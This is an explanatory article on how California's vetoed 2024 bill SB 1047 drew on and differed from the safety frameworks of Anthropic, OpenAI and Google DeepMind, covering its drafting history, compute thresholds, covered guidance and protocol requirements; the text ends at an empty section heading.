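# California's SB 1047 and the safety frameworks of AI developers: how far the 2024 bill turned company policy into law

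## The bill and the company frameworks it resembled

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a bill meant to prevent disasters involving the most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. If he had signed it, any company that wanted to train such a model would first have had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish a redacted copy and follow it. The protocol was meant to guard against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

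Several developers had already written similar policies for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer publicly names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own framework and to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller start-up. The campaign for the bill made the same comparison in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, writing that many leading developers already tested for dangerous capabilities and wrote protocols. The likeness is real, but both had a reason to stress it. Anthropic wanted a law that left companies free to decide what went into their plans,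 and the campaign wanted to show that the burden would be light.

### How a safety framework works

Developers cannot reliably predict what a large model will be able to do before they train it, so a framework relies on testing. The company first lists a few ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching someone with little scientific training through making a pathogen. For each danger, it defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. Staff then test each new generation of models to see how close it is to these thresholds.

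If the model falls well short of the threshold, work continues under the ordinary precautions. If it reaches the threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. Most of these either tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model) or limit what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or stops training until they are.

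The conditional form is appealing because a company does not have to settle in advance how dangerous its future models will be. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept it easily, since the most burdensome steps are required only if the tests go badly. Its weakness is that the company itself picks the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and can rewrite the document when it likes.

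Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the end of May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Anthropic classified its models at the time as level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. By July 2024 Anthropic had applied the policy to two major product launches, and it described the work as a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill.

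OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It committed to tracking four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate each model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would stop developing any model that still scored critical.

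Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, when SB 1047 was already far along in the Senate. The framework set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind presented it as a first version and aimed to have it working by early 2025, so it was still largely a plan in the summer of 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047.

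All three companies have since revised their frameworks. The 2023–2024 versions are the right ones to compare with SB 1047 because those were the ones available to Wiener, his allies and his opponents.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a meeting of governments and AI companies, 16 companies from around the world promised to publish safety frameworks. Most did not yet have one. The promise was voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it. The California Senate passed SB 1047 the same week.

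### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 under a slightly different name, as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This first text required a developer to decide, before training a large model, whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. A developer who could rule it out was exempt from most of the other duties, and one who could not had to write and follow a protocol. The California Legislature's text of 16 April made this decision optional and called it a "limited duty exemption".

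The bill passed the Senate with almost no opposition. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists committee votes of 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 in April and May, followed by a floor vote of 32–1 on 21 May.

The bill changed much more in the Assembly. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the exemption, so that every developer within the bill's scope would owe the full set of duties, and requiring audits by outside firms. The committee passed the amended bill 8–0, and the Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 on 2 July. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), summarising the 3 July text for its clients, wrote that the bill covered only models that had used more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that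 it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The biggest amendments came on 15 August, when the Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed the main ones. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a state regulator that earlier versions would have created. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the negligence standard in tort law, which asks what a careful person would have done in the same position. They also removed criminal penalties for perjury, limited the Attorney General's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred, and exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. Several of these changes match requests Anthropic made in its letter three weeks earlier.

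The amended text appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August before passing it 48–16 on 28 August. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed 30–9 on 29 August. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the August amendments had cut the bill back. The reason isn't clear from the vote counts, but by then OpenAI and several of California's members of Congress had come out against the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The legislature did not override the veto.

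The bill has twelve versions, counting the introduced and final texts. The table shows those that matter most for comparing it with the company frameworks. "Enrolled" is the legislature's term for the final text that goes to the governor. The enrolled text keeps the wording of 22 August, when the bill was last amended.

| Version | Models in scope | What the developer had to do | State bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
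| Introduced, 7 February | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance | Rule out a hazardous capability, or follow a protocol giving reasonable assurance | Frontier Model Division; Attorney General |
| Amended, 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing power to expect performance at least matching a 10^26 model of 2024 | As in February, but the ruling-out is an optional exemption | Frontier Model Division; Attorney General |
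| Amended, 3 July | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Follow a protocol giving reasonable assurance; no exemption | Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models; Attorney General |
| Amended, 19 and 22 August | As in July, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Take reasonable care; follow a protocol | Attorney General; Government Operations Agency |
| Enrolled, 3 September | As in August | As in August | Attorney General; Government Operations Agency, with the Board approving its rules |

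### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 had to define which models it covered, whereas a company's framework applies to the company's own models. The bill defined them mainly by the amount of computing used in training.

The central term in the enrolled bill is "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, based on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the 10^26 figure was already familiar from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

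A model had to pass both tests, the one for operations and the one for cost, so cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold without any amendment to the law. Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations means getting 10^18 operations per dollar. If the price of computing halved, a developer could run nearly 2 × 10^26 operations, almost double the stated limit, and still spend less than $100 million. From 2027 the state's existing Government Operations Agency would have reset the number of operations every year, but it had no power over the dollar figure, which only rose with inflation.

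The earlier versions of February and April also covered any model that performed about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, however little it had cost. That was closer to the companies' frameworks, which are based on what a model can do. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that amendments to the April text removed the performance clause. The change gave small developers certainty, but supporters of regulation complained that it would water down the bill's original intent and shorten its useful life. They had a point, because the cost of training a model with a given ability tends to fall every year, and the final wording did not cover a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train.

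The drafters also had to deal with copies and adaptations. Other people can take a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, and this can add abilities or strip out safeguards. The enrolled bill sorts the results by how much computing the fine-tuner used:

- Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model. The fine-tuner becomes its developer and owes all the duties.
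- Fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million but uses no more than 3 × 10^25 operations creates a "covered model derivative". So does making an unmodified copy, changing a copy in ways other than fine-tuning, or combining a copy with other software.
- A copy that someone fine-tunes for $10 million or less is, on the face of the text, neither of these.

At 10^18 operations per dollar, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the middle band would have run from $10 million to $30 million. Few people fine-tune someone else's model on that scale, as Anthropic said in its letter, which had asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

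The original developer's duties extended to derivatives of its model. Someone who downloaded a covered model and ran an exact copy was not a developer under the bill, but the company that had trained the model still had to take reasonable care that such copies did not cause a critical harm. This worried companies and researchers who release model weights for anyone to download, and the $10 million floor was partly a response to their concern. The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no agency could change the floor, and that nobody would take on duties unless they did the full $10 million of fine-tuning themselves.

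### Who would have enforced it

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a duty to check whether those companies followed their frameworks. SB 1047 would have given that job to California's Attorney General, who could have sued developers for breaking the law. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold. They would have applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order against the company, so the August amendments left some pre-harm enforcement (legal action over poor precautions before anything has gone wrong) in place.

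The February version of the bill gave the state a larger role than later versions did. The Frontier Model Division was to review a yearly certification from each developer, publish summaries, charge fees, and issue standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". The Attorney General had to sue on finding reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. By 16 April the bill had made suing optional, and by the end of August it no longer included the Division.

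The bill still let the Government Operations Agency update the computing thresholds, regulate audits and issue guidance. The agency's regulations and guidance needed approval from the nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. No member could hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

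## Where the drafters' concepts came from

Five months before he introduced SB 1047, Wiener published an outline of it as a separate bill, SB 294. This was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature would like to do and leaves the rules for later. It was too late in the year to move a full bill through the normal process, and Wiener wanted comments on the idea over the autumn. BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) records in a later update that SB 294 went no further.

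Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the outline of the legislation in a September 2023 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Under the outline, laboratories would have to "practice responsible scaling" by rigorously testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they planned to respond if the tests found a danger. Wiener may have taken the idea from Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month.

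### Three publications in two weeks

The dates don't support that conclusion:

- 13 September 2023: Wiener made SB 294 public, and TIME magazine ran an exclusive report on it.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published its RSP.
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals, a Berkeley group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published a post on what any responsible scaling policy should contain and urged developers to adopt one.

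Wiener's outline came out six days before the RSP, so his staff cannot have taken the phrase from the published policy, although drafts may have circulated earlier. More likely, both documents drew the idea from the same source. ARC Evals, now called METR, was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded. Wiener's office listed ARC among the groups it consulted on SB 294, and the press release quotes Christiano in support. He argued that most of the risk would go away if laboratories had "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities" and reacted appropriately, and that California could require such policies.

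Christiano was describing a safety framework, and SB 294 asked for something very close to one. Companies at the frontier would have had to present plans covering:

- the safety risks they were testing for
- how they meant to improve the tests over time
- what they would do in response to warning signs
- the conditions under which they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model

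Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these tests, responses and stopping points into their own documents later that year. This is the best evidence that the drafters and the companies got their ideas from the same source, but it is still circumstantial as to the wording, because neither Wiener nor Christiano said who had proposed which item.

Other parts of the outline went beyond what a company could adopt for itself. A state body would review the plans and carry out audits, developers who failed to take precautions would face "strong liability", and cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. The law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that Wiener had not defined a "frontier" model. His office had written only that the amount of computing power used in training would trigger the duties.

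### What Wiener and the sponsors acknowledged

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it with its legislative author and often help write it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California, which works on economic policy and the power of large companies.

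Wiener acknowledged the borrowing most plainly in a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed for its hearing on 2 April 2024, where he described the bill's duties as "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers in the industry itself". He was answering the complaint that the bill would hurt innovation, so he had good reason to make the duties sound familiar. He named no company or document. The statement is good evidence that he had company practice in mind, but weak evidence that his staff worked from the RSP or the Preparedness Framework.

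The committee's staff supported the claim with two other examples. The first was the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as biological misuse before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The second was testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Both examples show that testing and security were already company practice, but neither contains capability thresholds, the distinctive feature of a safety framework.

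The sponsors made similar statements. Encode Justice told the committee that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies". The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, the group that had helped to popularise responsible scaling policies, as warning that it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not cause catastrophic harm. Economic Security California wrote mainly about the control that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have over cloud computing and large models. It supported the rules requiring transparent prices, which had no counterpart in the companies' frameworks and which Wiener dropped in August.

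It is harder to establish which clauses the sponsors wrote. They were close to the drafting and certainly knew what the drafters intended. Staff of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on an explanation from "the author and sponsors" when they examined an awkward exception in the definition of critical harm. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later wrote the campaign's account of the August amendments. In these statements, however, none of the three groups claimed to have written any particular clause.

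Wiener's staff also looked to the federal government. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office's press release for SB 1047, said the bill would help to put into law the best practices of a new safety consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had launched the consortium that same day, so it had no practices yet. Until NIST produced something, the drafters could look only to what companies and outside testers were already doing.

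### The positive safety determination

The part of the early bill that most resembles a company framework is the "positive safety determination". This was a developer's formal finding that a model did not have a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024 set out the procedure as follows:

1. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It had to leave a reasonable margin for safety. It also had to allow for changes after training, such as fine-tuning the model, connecting it to other tools or removing its safeguards.
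2. If the developer could exclude the danger, it certified this to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and gave its reasons. It then escaped most of the remaining duties, though it still had to report safety incidents.
3. If it could not, it could still train the model, but only after putting cybersecurity, a means of shutting the model down and a written protocol in place. It could not start if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
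4. After training, the developer ran the tests in its protocol and asked the question again. If the results now ruled out a hazardous capability, it could certify that and escape the duties that applied to releasing and operating the model.
5. If it still could not rule out the danger, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards and certify its compliance every year. It had to hold back a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

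The bill also gave developers a shortcut. They could clear a model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, provided that it had no greater general ability either. The safe model could be one too small for the bill to cover, or a covered model that a developer had already cleared. This would have helped companies behind the leaders, but not a company training the most capable model in the world, which would have had no stronger model to compare it with.

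A developer that made a mistake in good faith could avoid liability if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. This did not protect a developer that had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it by the time of release. So if OpenAI had found a weakness in a standard test for biological misuse, Anthropic could not have relied on the same test without risking liability.

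### Rule-out tests and safety margins

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to know whether tests could show that a model was still short of a dangerous level. The 2023 RSP required Anthropic to test a model each time its "effective compute" (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning somewhat below the level it was worried about, leaving a buffer in case the next model improved quickly. The bill's "reasonable margin for safety" serves the same purpose as this buffer.

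OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. To find out the worst the model could do, OpenAI would test versions without safeguards, including versions its staff had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Similarly, the bill counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

Both frameworks were public before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the drafters could have read them. But no statement by Wiener, the sponsors or the committees links the clause to either document, and anyone who had worked on testing models would have known about margins and fine-tuning.

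The bill also differed from the frameworks in what happened after a good result. At Anthropic, a model that passed its tests stayed at AI Safety Level 2, which had its own security and release measures, and the company still had to run the next round of tests. Under the bill, a developer that ruled out the danger was exempt from most of the requirements. It could also rule out the danger before training, based on a prediction, whereas both companies relied on tests of existing models.

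### How the exemption disappeared

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the required prediction a "catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had shown the model to be safe. The state Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill. A developer only had to determine whether it could make the safety finding, and if it could not, it could still train the model under the bill's safety protocol. The committee expected most developers to be unable to make the finding.

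The committee was right about the text, but its answer also showed that the first step would have done little for the leading companies. They would have had to write a protocol anyway, and the exemption could have helped them only after training.

Two weeks later, in the California Legislature's text of 16 April, the finding became the optional "limited duty exemption". The new name described the legal effect and no longer sounded like a certification that the model was safe. The test stayed the same at first, but by early June the drafters had replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance", the phrase the protocol already used. Reasonable care replaced that phrase in August.

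The Chamber of Commerce repeated the catch-22 argument almost word for word against the renamed exemption, this time with more success. For the hearing on 18 June, staff of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". They added their own argument that, since the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The committee therefore removed the exemption.

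The opponents had won the argument about the exemption, but the resulting bill was stricter. A month earlier, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) had assured developers that they were "in the clear" if they tested a model and found no sign of extremely hazardous abilities. That was no longer quite true, because a developer with clean results would still have to keep its protocol up to date, certify its compliance every year and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

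This change moved the bill away from the frameworks in one respect, because a good test result no longer lifted the heavier duties. It also moved the bill closer to them, because a company stays under its own safety framework after one model passes its tests, and after June a developer likewise stayed under the bill's regime.

### Covered guidance

The clearest attempt to turn company practice into law was a clause on "covered guidance". In the text of 8 April, the California Legislature listed three kinds:

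- guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division
- industry best practices, including the precautions and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models", together with standards that experts in universities or non-profits generally recognised
- safety standards from standard-setting organisations

A developer had to incorporate all covered guidance when making a positive safety determination. If it could not make one, it had to "implement all covered guidance" before training.

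Read literally, the clause could have turned one company's voluntary promise into a legal duty for its competitors, without a vote by the legislature or a regulation from the state. If Anthropic had begun testing its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and Google DeepMind had tested less often, the Attorney General could have argued that Google DeepMind had to adopt Anthropic's schedule, because it was a testing procedure of a comparable developer. The clause would have stopped a company from falling far behind the others. It might also have made companies slower to announce strict practices, since each would have had reason to fear that a competitor's lawyers would treat the announcement as a burden on everyone. The word "all" was unworkable where two companies had adopted incompatible procedures.

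The trade associations objected that nobody could tell what would qualify as an industry best practice or which standard-setting organisations counted. They wanted the state to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to finish its work. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was changing too fast to list the right practices. California's Senate Judiciary Committee partly sided with the critics, calling the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

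The amendments of 16 April removed the standards of academic and non-profit experts and of standard-setting organisations from the definition of covered guidance. They limited the rest to guidance relevant to managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. But the California Legislature kept the practices of comparable developers in the definition, and it kept the duty to implement all covered guidance. The change therefore gave the companies more weight and outside experts such as METR less.

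The same text also brought company practice into jury instructions. The Frontier Model Division was to propose instructions for cases under the bill, and these had to take account of whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of comparable developers. This was a less strict way to use company practice as a standard, because a jury could weigh the comparison against other considerations.

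In June the Assembly committee replaced covered guidance with a requirement that developers "consider" applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. Section 22603(i) of the enrolled bill kept that verb. The enrolled bill also required a developer to review its protocol each year in the light of "industry best practices" and change it if necessary. A developer could have looked at a competitor's practice, rejected it for good reasons and still met both requirements, so other companies' practices no longer dictated its decisions.

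### Sources outside the industry

Several of the bill's best-known features did not come from the companies. The 10^26 figure is the one in President Biden's executive order, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. SB 294 had already proposed a trigger based on computing power, but the number came later. Neither the RSP nor the Preparedness Framework had such a fixed figure. They used computing power relative to the company's previous model to decide when to test again.

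Wiener used the companies' test results to justify the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. He told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had probably been trained with about 10^25. Tests by developers and independent auditors suggested that these models were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs. He therefore thought it prudent to start testing for hazardous capabilities at ten times that size.

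The committee also combined wording from NIST and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to define artificial intelligence. CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, grew out of a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud, as Senator Scott Wiener's office had acknowledged when it announced SB 294.

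The idea of reasonableness in every version of the bill came from tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and losses. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener argued that California already required developers to take reasonable care not to cause harm, and that his bill only spelled out what this meant for very large models. He also wanted to count only "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine. Anthropic had drawn a similar comparison in the RSP, but Wiener cited frameworks from Stanford and Princeton researchers instead.

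Wiener wrote that prominent figures in AI had urged him to make developers automatically liable for any damage, to require a state licence before the release of a frontier model, and to let any member of the public sue. He rejected all three ideas as too harsh.

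## The written protocol compared with the frameworks

Anthropic's remark that the protocol resembled the companies' frameworks in spirit is easiest to test against the final text, the California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Section 22602(o) defines the protocol, and section 22603(a)(3) lists nine requirements for it.

The first of the definition's two parts required the protocol to consist of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing the risks of developing and operating covered models. Anthropic (2023) used almost the same words to announce the RSP, calling the policy a series of "technical and organizational protocols" to help the company "manage the risks of developing" more capable systems. The drafters could have taken "technical and organisational" from European data-protection law, where it is a stock pair. But the rest of the phrase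 matches too, and the match is closer than any in the clauses on testing.

Second, the protocol had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, and of giving outsiders access to it. The companies had promised this only for particular situations, such as when a model's abilities had made its safeguards inadequate.

### The nine items

This section compares the bill's written protocol with version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP (2023), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. None of the companies was trying to satisfy a statute, so "met" in the table means that the company could have used the passage in a protocol with little change. "Partly met" means that the company addressed the point but left out something the bill required, usually detail.

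| Item in section 22603(a)(3) | Anthropic, RSP v1.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care | Partly met. Security and release measures for AI Safety Levels 2 and 3, none yet for level 4 | Partly met. Risk scores limit release and development, but the security measures are ones the company "might" need | Partly met. Five levels of security and four of release safeguards, with no decision on which threshold calls for which |
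| (B) Objective requirements that a third party can readily check | Partly met. Fixed testing intervals and a 50% pass mark, but on placeholder tasks | Partly met. A clear rule on release, but "X%" where the tests need numbers | Absent. The company is "aiming to" test at intervals, and the pass marks are still to come |
| (C) A testing procedure for the model and its derivatives | Partly met. Full tests for autonomy, with tests for misuse still in development | Partly met. Tests with and without safeguards, but every example is "illustrative" | Partly met. "Early warning evaluations", in outline only |
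| (D) How the tests deal with post-training modifications | Met. Tests use fine-tuning, tools and supporting software, up to 1% of training cost | Partly met. Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse, with no stated budget | Partly met. Counts "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning, with methods still in development |
| (E) How the tests deal with use of the model to modify or build other models | Partly met. One of five autonomy tasks; AI research appears only in a sketch of level 4 | Partly met. The autonomy ratings cover AI research, with one undeveloped example test | Partly met. Two thresholds for machine-learning research, no tests yet |
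| (F) How the developer will fulfil its duties under the act | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| (G) How it will put the safeguards in place | Partly met. Security themes in an appendix, and a promise of a fuller list | Partly met. Names the teams and the decision-makers, but leaves the measures open | Partly met. Lists measures for each level, for implementation by early 2025 |
| (H) The conditions for a full shutdown | Partly met. Conditions for pausing training and locking down the weights, none for withdrawing every copy | Partly met. Development stops if the score with safeguards is still "critical" | Partly met. A hold on further work or release, or "additional protocols" instead |
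| (I) The procedure for changing the protocol | Met. The board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Met. An advisory group reviews, the leadership decides, the board can reverse | Absent. Periodic review, and new versions "as appropriate" |

The gap on item (F) was minor, because no company had reason to describe its duties under a bill that had not become law. To close the more important gaps, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to add detail, while Google DeepMind would have had to write most of its protocol from scratch.

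Item (A) was the most demanding of the nine, although it named no specific safeguards. The developer could choose its own protections, but they had to amount to reasonable care if staff carried them out successfully. This committed the developer to claiming that its plan was good enough, a claim the companies had avoided. Anthropic did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, OpenAI described its risk levels as speculative, and Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory. The bill allowed for the same doubt in the annual statement of compliance to the Attorney General, where the developer had to assess the risk that the protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it.

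### Testing under items (C), (D) and (E)

All three companies planned to test their models each time effective compute had grown by a set multiple, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require about six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests for every three months of fine-tuning.

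The interval between tests has to be shorter than the safety margin, or a model can pass from safe to dangerous between two rounds. Anthropic aimed to set its warning level at about one-sixth of the effective compute of the level it was worried about. A model that only just missed the warning could grow fourfold before the next round and would still have to grow 1.5-fold to reach that level. Google DeepMind's interval and minimum margin were both sixfold, so in the worst case a model could reach the threshold just as the next tests began. SB 1047 did not set an interval, so a developer could have adopted any of these schedules and defended it as reasonable.

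Anthropic's framework was the most exact about post-training modifications. It classed a model as AI Safety Level 3 if the model already had the dangerous ability or could acquire it through extra work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of fine-tuning, added tools and better prompting. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could easily train its safeguards away for that sum. Item (D) had no such limit, and the bill's category of derivatives included fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, so Anthropic would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with more expensive modifications.

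Item (E) covered models that help someone build or alter another model, for example by stripping out its safeguards. Google DeepMind addressed this most directly, with one threshold for a model that could speed up algorithmic progress threefold and another for a model that could automate AI research entirely. OpenAI's "critical" rating for autonomy included a model that could do AI research alone, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power a training run needs. Anthropic's one relevant test in 2023 required the model to fine-tune a small open-source language model so that it insulted any user who asked about its birthday and otherwise behaved normally. Anthropic added a full threshold for AI research in October 2024, a few weeks after the veto.

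### In place before training

Section 22603 also regulated what a developer did with the protocol after writing it. The developer had to have the protocol in place before beginning to train a covered model.

The companies' timetables were looser than the bill's. Anthropic, which compared its method to "building the airplane while flying it," had defined the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 and promised to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. Google DeepMind published its thresholds months before it expected to have the framework in use. Both approaches could have been partly compatible with the bill, which let a developer amend its protocol during training but required some testing procedure before training began.

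In its July letter, Anthropic objected that a training run may last several months and that no company can describe every later test reproducibly before the run starts. The enrolled bill largely accommodated this objection. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure at the outset, but the developer did not have to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them until before release, and then only "as and when reasonably possible".

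### Following the protocol "as written"

Once training began, the developer had to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol "as written". None of the companies had bound itself so strictly. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designated made every decision by default and could do so without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence on risk, though the board could overrule him. Google DeepMind could respond to a worrying test result by putting the model on hold or by running more precise tests.

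A developer could have written exceptions like these into its protocol, and using them would then have complied with it. But item (A) required the protocol to amount to reasonable care with its exceptions included. An emergency clause like Anthropic's might well have met that standard, but a clause that let the chief executive waive any test for any reason probably would not have.

The other lawful way to avoid a commitment in the protocol was to amend it. The developer would have had to publish a material change and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days of making it, so staff could have worked under new rules for up to a month before the public heard of them. Anthropic made a stricter promise, to record any change in its published policy before putting the change into effect. No one could enforce that promise, whereas a developer that missed the bill's deadline would have been breaking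 the law. OpenAI's procedure made changes visible to its board and staff but set no date for telling the public. Google DeepMind said it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate".

Anthropic also went further than the bill with its business partners. The bill's duty to follow the protocol covered the developer's employees and contractors, and models that the developer controlled. Anthropic promised to bind the companies distributing its models by contract to the same or similar safety measures.

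### Who was responsible

The bill required developers to designate senior personnel to ensure, monitor and report on compliance. Anthropic already had such a person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The reports had to point out any shortcomings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post for the first year.

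That arrangement would have satisfied the bill, which did not require the responsible person to be independent of the people building the models. The bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign the annual statement of compliance, so at Anthropic in 2024 the same person could have overseen compliance, certified it to the state and led the company's technical work.

OpenAI divided the job instead of creating a single post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Its Preparedness team wrote a monthly report, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group forwarded recommendations, and the chief executive decided. The board of directors was to oversee how the leadership carried out the framework. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework did not give the job to any officer or committee.

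### Review, publication and record-keeping

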